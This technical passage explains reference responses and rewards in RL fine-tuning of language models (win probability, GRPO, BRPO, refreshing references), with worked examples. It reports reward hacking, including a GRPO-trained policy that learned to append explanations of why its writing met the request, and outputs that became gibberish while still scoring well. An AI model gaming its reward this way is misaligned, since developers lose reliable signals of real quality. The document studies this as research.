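*DRIFT* (2025) reports a similar decline with SPIN, a method that always treats the dataset's response as better than the policy's own. On UltraFeedback, one round of SPIN lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 48.7 to 35.1, and a second round lowered it to 25.9. SPIN's assumption is wrong when the policy already writes better responses than the dataset's.

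A weak reference response does less harm than a weak training target because the policy doesn't have to imitate it. Its main drawback is that the win probability and the log score saturate early.

Developers therefore often keep an old dataset's prompts and replace its responses. Shi and colleagues, for example, had DeepSeek-V3 answer UltraFeedback's prompts. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, a reward model that scores an output by its consistency with a reference response. For policy training, the developers took 1.25 million prompts, mostly from public datasets such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and generated a new reference for each with a model chosen at random from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper calls its references "human-preferred", but no person took part in choosing the ones used for policy training.

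Replacing the responses also improves the comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generates new responses to existing prompts and chooses which pairs to annotate. The resulting data produced substantially better results than the original UltraFeedback, Skywork and Tulu 3 preference datasets. Part of the gain may come from the choice of pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of newer responses.

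### Responses the reward model has already seen

A dataset response has another problem when the reward model learned from the same comparisons. The training loss for a pair is

−log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows. Once the reward model can recognise the pair, it can reduce the loss by widening the gap beyond what the difference in quality justifies. This inflates the reward for the preferred response but not for a new output.

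When annotators rank K responses to a prompt, each response appears in K − 1 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all these comparisons together made the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. Processing all comparisons for a prompt in one step stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out data.

Suppose overfitting raises the reward of the dataset's answer about Australia from 2.5 to 3.5. The new output's win probability then falls from 0.82 to 0.62, although neither text has changed. If the limerick prompt wasn't in the reward model's training data, its reference keeps the correct reward. Overfitting can therefore distort comparisons between prompts even when the references are equally good.

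The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards, so some of the error may be that the rejected response's reward is too low. In the reproduction of the summarisation work, the average reward of preferred responses fluctuated during training instead of rising steadily. If overfitting raises one reward as much as it lowers the other, the average of the two doesn't change. That average is then a safer reference reward than the preferred response's reward alone, and it doesn't depend on whether the annotator chose correctly.

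A developer can avoid the problem by using separate prompts for the reward model and the policy, as Wang et al. and Eisenstein et al. did by splitting the helpfulness data in half. Using a new response to an old prompt also helps. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) points out that a reward model can't memorise a response's reward if only the prompts overlap and different models wrote the responses.

The developer can gauge the overrating by comparing the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in the training data with the gap in similar held-out pairs. If the training gap is 2 points and the held-out gap is 1, overfitting has added about 1 point. An unknown part of that point comes from overrating the preferred responses, and the rest from underrating the rejected ones.

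### A minimum standard written by hand

For some requirements, a developer can write an acceptable response to use as the reference. Wang and colleagues did this for harmlessness, using variations of "I can't answer that". A refusal is rarely harmful, so they considered a response good enough if people would judge it more harmless than a refusal.

A refusal used as the reference has almost the same text for every prompt, but the reward model scores it separately for each one, so its reward varies. Centring therefore still removes the prompt offset, which a fixed reference reward of 0 would not do.

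The log score suits a minimum standard because it saturates only above the reference. Training therefore focuses on removing harmful responses, since making a harmless response even more cautious raises the score only slightly.

The same reference, a refusal, doesn't work for helpfulness because almost any real attempt is more helpful. Suppose a refusal has a helpfulness reward of −3 on prompt A and −4 on prompt B. An average starting-model response already beats it with a probability of 0.998 on A and 0.95 on B, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore used the 85th percentile of the starting model's samples as the reference for helpfulness.

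A hand-written reference can set a standard that doesn't depend on the starting model. If most of that model's answers name Sydney as Australia's capital, a developer can write "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as the reference. An answer that names Sydney should then score below the reference, however well written it is, if the reward model or judge detects the error.

Writing the reference by hand can also make scores more comparable across prompts. When the reference is a refusal, the win probability is the chance of being judged more harmless than a refusal. Equal win probabilities on two prompts therefore mean equal harmlessness only if refusing is equally harmless on both. If a user describes the symptoms of an overdose, "I can't answer that" may be harmful, and a policy shouldn't get a win probability of one half for matching it. For such prompts, the developer could write a different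 minimum response that tells the user to call emergency services.

Even if a refusal sets a suitable minimum for harmlessness, a policy that refuses every request matches it every time without being useful, so the developer needs a separate reward for helpfulness. When Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards, they used the starting model's median harmlessness reward as the reference instead of the refusal, and trained only on prompts from the helpfulness dataset.

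A stock reply can't serve as the minimum standard for a limerick, so someone would have to write a minimum-standard reference for each prompt. This is a lot of work, and the standard would depend on each writer's skill. The effort is easier to justify where even strong models are unreliable. Shi and colleagues found that high-quality human-written references improved the judgements of GPT-4o, which was strong enough to write references for the weaker judges in their study.

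## References drawn from the policy while it trains

A reference response stays the same during training unless the developer replaces it. If training works, the policy's outputs become much better than the reference, and a score that saturates then gives nearly the same value to the policy's better and worse outputs. To avoid this, a developer can take the reference from the policy as it trains, so that the reference improves too.

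### How a fixed reference ages

Suppose the reference reward is the starting model's mean, which is 3 on prompt A (the capital of Australia) and −1 on prompt B (the limerick). The table tracks a typical output as training raises the policy's mean reward. The figures are the same for both prompts because they depend only on how far the output's reward exceeds the reference reward.

| Rise in the policy's mean reward | Win probability | Slope, as a share of the starting slope | Groups of eight with no signal, if the judge says only win or lose |
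|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 79% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 18% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 3% | 95% |

At the start of training, an output one point better than usual gains 0.23 in win probability. After the usual reward has risen by 5 points, the same improvement gains 0.004. The gain in log score shrinks about as much, and the gain in rank among starting-model samples shrinks sooner. The gain in plain centred reward stays the same.

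Any fixed standard, even a correct answer, can become less informative as the policy improves. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a maths training run in which 443 more prompts had become saturated by step 80, while accuracy on a competition test rose from 22 to 33 percent.

### A fault or a brake

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) considered using a good response from an earlier round of training as the reference, but found that the policy soon surpassed it and that comparison with a weaker text could hold back learning. They give no figures for this.

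*Writing-RL* reports that references written by the initial policy saturated quickly and halted progress, but its figures suggest the harm was small. The policy trained against them scored 86.80 on WritingBench, a test of long-form writing, compared with 86.98 for one trained against answers from the stronger Qwen-Plus. Both started from 83.71, so if saturation stopped the learning, it did so after nearly all of the improvement. Training against the best available reference for each prompt gave 82.51, below the starting score, so references that were too strong did far more harm than references the policy had surpassed.

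Fu and colleagues want increases in reward to add less to the score as the policy improves. Once a policy's mean reward on prompt A is 8, raising it to 20 by exploiting the reward model can add less than 0.01 to the win probability. The KL penalty doesn't shrink in the same way, so it increasingly outweighs the remaining gain. When they extended training from one pass through the data to two, the policy trained on win probabilities kept its high win rate, while two rival methods without a reference response declined. In another experiment, with the larger Gemma2-9B and PPO, the policy trained on raw rewards collapsed to a win rate of zero and the one trained on win probabilities remained stable.

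The slope falls gradually, though. At a win probability of 0.8, it is still 64 percent of its starting value, and Fu and colleagues found that win probability is a poorer guide to quality beyond that point. They also acknowledge that their method does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the policy near its best for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at a good moment.

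Whether fading helps therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is. If an outside judge's win rate has stopped rising with the reward, a stronger signal would mostly train the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. If the win rate is still rising with the reward, the old reference is limiting the policy's improvement.

### The group as its own reference

The most common moving reference is the mean reward of several outputs that the policy has just written for the same prompt. For a group with mean reward m and standard deviation s, GRPO scores output i as

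(rᵢ − m) / s.

Leave-one-out methods subtract the mean of the other outputs instead, so that an output's own reward doesn't affect its reference. In a group of G outputs, the result is

rᵢ − (mean of the others) = (rᵢ − m) × G/(G − 1).

The two subtractions differ only by a constant factor, which is 4/3 in a group of four. Suppose the policy's mean reward on prompt A has risen to 4 and it writes four answers:

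| Reward | Minus the group mean | Minus the mean of the others | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −2.00 | −1.18 |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.57 |

A fixed reference reward subtracted beforehand cancels in all of these scores, and GRPO's division also cancels a change of scale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove both by replacing every reward r with br + c, where b is positive. The mean becomes bm + c and the standard deviation becomes bs, so the score is

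(brᵢ + c − bm − c) / (bs) = (rᵢ − m) / s.

The contrastive reward of Shen and colleagues would have no effect under GRPO. Its stored reference rewards would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and the multiplier that probably explains much of its success under PPO would cancel when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

A curve such as the sigmoid doesn't cancel, because it changes the gaps between outputs by different amounts. Even so, its effect under GRPO was smaller. Fu and colleagues trained four base models with GRPO, in groups of five, on conversations from HH-RLHF:

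- With Gemma2-2B, raw rewards and win probabilities both gave stable training.
- With Gemma2-9B, both runs showed mild reward hacking late in training.
- With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate under raw rewards fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while the run on win probabilities ended near 0.62.
- With Qwen3-4B, raw rewards finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81.

Besides the lack of a critic, GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the smaller effect. Suppose training adds another 4 points to each of the four rewards, raising them to 6.5, 7.5, 8 and 10. Against the old reference reward of 3, the win probabilities are all between 0.97 and 1, so they barely differ. GRPO then subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation of about 0.01, which produces scores of −1.63, 0.09, 0.50 and 1.04.

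The fading no longer slows training much, since the scores are as large as they were at the start. The relative scores still differ, with the best output getting 1.04 instead of 1.57 and the worst getting a heavier penalty. That may be why the win probability softened the decline of the Llama policy without preventing it. For the fading to slow training, a developer would have to subtract the group mean without dividing.

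### One random output as the reference

A judge that only compares texts gives no rewards to average. Jia and colleagues therefore pick one output from the group at random and have the judge compare the whole group with it. They call the method Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). The judge writes a critique and gives each of the two texts a score S from 0 to 10, and output i receives

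Rᵢ = 1 if Sᵢ > S_ref in every vote, and −1 otherwise.

This number goes straight into the policy update, with no further centring or division. A reference that is unusually good or bad would give nearly all outputs the same score, so BRPO drops the prompt from the batch if

|R₁ + … + R_G| / G > 0.6.

For the first group of four, a judge that agrees with the rewards would produce these scores:

| Reward of the reference | Output with 2.5 | Output with 3.5 | Output with 4 | Output with 6 | Prompt kept? |
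|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Average over kept references | −1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | |

An output's average score depends on its rank in the group, so the step in reward from 3.5 to 4 counts as much as the step from 4 to 6. GRPO on the rewards makes the second step four times as large as the first. In any single update, the score also depends on which reference was drawn. The output with a reward of 4 gets 1 against two of the kept references and −1 against the third, which is itself.

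Jia and colleagues use groups of sixteen, where the rule drops a prompt if at least 13 scores are the same. If the judge ranked the outputs consistently and without ties, choosing any of the four best or three worst as the reference would lead to the prompt being dropped. The rule may therefore discard a large share of the generated text. But BRPO needs only about one comparison per output, while comparing every pair in the group would take 120.

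Two policies were trained with BRPO and two with GRPO, the latter using an ordinary reward model. In each pair, one policy started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which has not been fine-tuned, and the other from a model already fine-tuned for writing. The in-house test has 211 prompts and uses a separate reward model trained on preferences about responses to those prompts.

| | WritingBench | In-house test |
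|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, GRPO with reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, GRPO with reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, BRPO | 8.68 | 3.93 |

BRPO won both comparisons on the in-house test and lost both on WritingBench. Jia and colleagues discount the WritingBench score of 8.87 because that policy's responses had become gibberish, which WritingBench failed to penalise. They don't raise this objection to the score of 8.77. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned BRPO policy in 28 cases and its GRPO counterpart in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that chance could explain.

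The evidence on reward hacking is clearer. The GRPO policy trained from the base model learned to append explanations of why its writing met the user's request, with an average length of 417. With BRPO, the average was 58, less than half that of the fine-tuned model. The comparing judge was less accurate than the reward model on both in-house preference tests (57.5 against 64.7 percent on creative writing), so accuracy on such tests doesn't explain the result. But the experiment changed the judge and the reference together, so finding out how much the moving reference contributed would require a run with the same judge and a fixed reference.

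### Chasing a moving target

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue against taking references from the current policy. As the policy improves, its references improve too, so the score of an unchanged text can fall. On prompt A, an answer with a reward of 4 has a win probability of 0.73 when the policy's mean reward is 3, but only 0.27 when the mean is 5. They argue that the objective therefore shifts with every update, which adds noise and destabilises training.

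Drawing references from the current policy partly amounts to ordinary centring. Subtracting the group mean has the same effect. An answer with a reward of 4 gets a positive score in a weak group and a negative one in a strong group, but the best policy under the plain reward stays the same. The derivation also includes a term for how each update changes the references. Training normally leaves this term out by treating the references as fixed during the update. Including it would make the full gradient zero, because a policy beats itself half the time whatever it writes.

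*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) shows that when a policy trains on comparisons within a group of its responses, each update on average follows the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. This is a sensible goal for one step, but a series of such steps may not produce overall improvement. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, a policy could keep beating its previous version and eventually return to where it began. A fixed reference would reveal this, since the win rate against it would stop rising.

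When rewards are random, an action can also win more often but earn less on average. An action that earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise usually beats one that always earns 0, although its average is −1.1. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that comparison-based training can favor the action with the lower average in such cases.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained policies that reasoned before answering. They counted each output's wins against either the other seven outputs in its group or eight fixed references, and the two kinds of reference performed similarly.

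| Judge and reference | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B judge, other outputs | 36.4 | 8.8 | 55.6 |
| 3B judge, fixed references | 35.8 | 9.8 | 56.8 |
| 8B judge, other outputs | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| 8B judge, fixed references | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |

The fixed references did better in five of the six comparisons, by at most 2 points. They also required more verdicts from the judge, because comparing eight outputs with eight references takes 64, while comparing all pairs in the group takes 28. This mildly supports using fixed references for a training run of this size (7,500 prompts), but it doesn't show what would happen in a run long enough for the references to become outdated.

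### What group scores hide

Subtracting a group's mean makes its average score zero on every prompt and at every stage of training. These three groups get exactly the same GRPO scores of −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57:

| Group | Rewards | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, early | 2.5, 3.5, 4, 6 | 4 |
| Prompt A, later | 6.5, 7.5, 8, 10 | 8 |
| Prompt B | −1.25, −0.75, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 |

A positive score means only that an output's reward was above the average for the answers to the same prompt. If all four answers say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the best-written one still gets 1.57, and training makes it more likely. The scores also don't show that the policy has improved by 4 points on prompt A, whether limericks are harder than capitals, or that the limericks' rewards are closer together.

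Developers therefore need something outside the group to measure progress. Jia and colleagues used their separate reward model, and Fu and colleagues tracked the win rate against the starting model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection compared its checkpoints with six models, from weak to strong, on 455 prompts. Fixed references remain useful for measuring progress even when the references used in training change.

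The lost information about difficulty also affects where training puts its effort. Matrenok and colleagues want the policy to succeed at least once in k attempts, which means concentrating on hard prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards, they show that the developer can achieve this by multiplying the reward by

k(1 − p)^(k−1),

where p is the success rate that the best policy would reach on the prompt. With k equal to 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a success rate of 0.1 and 0.004 for a success rate of 0.9. To keep GRPO's division from cancelling the multiplier, the developer would have to leave the division out or vary beta from prompt to prompt instead, which leads to the same best policy.

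### Refreshing the reference between rounds

A compromise is to keep the reference fixed for a while, then replace it with new outputs from the improved policy. In the example, replacing it whenever the policy's mean reward has risen by 1 would keep the typical win probability between 0.50 and 0.73. The slope would stay at or above 79 percent of its starting value, whereas with the original reference it would fall to 3 percent after a rise of 5. Generating one new reference for each prompt at every refresh takes much less compute than generating one at every step.

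*Writing-RL* tests a related method that changes the reference as the policy improves on each prompt. Before training, the developers collect responses to each prompt from the initial policy and four stronger models and sort them by quality. The weakest response is the first reference. When the policy's output beats it, the next response on the list becomes the reference for that prompt.

This schedule raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three writing benchmarks from 82.17 to 84.49. A fixed two-stage schedule reached 83.83, and mixing the data without a schedule reached 83.41. This ranking fits the idea that references should improve as the policy does. But the lead over the fixed schedule is only 0.66 points, and scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between repeated evaluations of the same model.

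The promotion rule may also raise the reference too quickly. A single win is enough, and the reference never moves back down. A policy with a 27 percent chance of beating a reference needs fewer than four attempts on average to do so, and then faces a harder one. Requiring several wins would keep one lucky output or mistaken verdict from raising the reference too early.

Refreshing the reference response is different from refreshing the reference policy in the KL penalty, though a developer might use the same saved copy of the policy for both. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows how strongly refreshing the reference policy affects training. With right-or-wrong rewards, each exact round of training multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β), and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round. If the starting model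 succeeds once in sixteen attempts and β is 1, the success rate is 15 percent after one round, 57 percent after three and 91 percent after five. With a fixed reference policy, it would stay at 15 percent however long training lasted.

Five rounds with a beta of 1 have the same target as one round with a beta of 0.2, so refreshing the reference policy amounts to weakening the penalty in stages. In a small simulation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), training continued to improve when the reference policy was reset. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that such resets weaken the tie to the original model's abilities, and considers a refresh about every 100 steps safe only for algorithms designed around it. It recommends keeping the original reference policy and either raising beta or stopping earlier if the penalty is meant to protect those abilities.

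A developer can refresh the reference responses without changing the penalty. The policy then gets a usable training signal again, and the penalty still measures the policy's distance from the starting model. However, the old reference had begun to slow further optimization, and replacing it removes that restraint. Before each refresh, it helps to check with an outside judge that the policy's recent gains are real.

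When the developer replaces the reference with a typical output from the current policy, the win probability drops back to about one half, so the developer can't compare it directly with earlier values. With an ordinary reward model, the developer can add the policy's leads over successive references. If the policy led the first reference by 1 point when it was replaced, and now leads the second by 0.4, it leads the first by 1.4 and has a 0.80 probability of beating it. With a judge that compares outputs, this sum may be wrong, so the developer should have the judge compare new outputs directly with the first reference.
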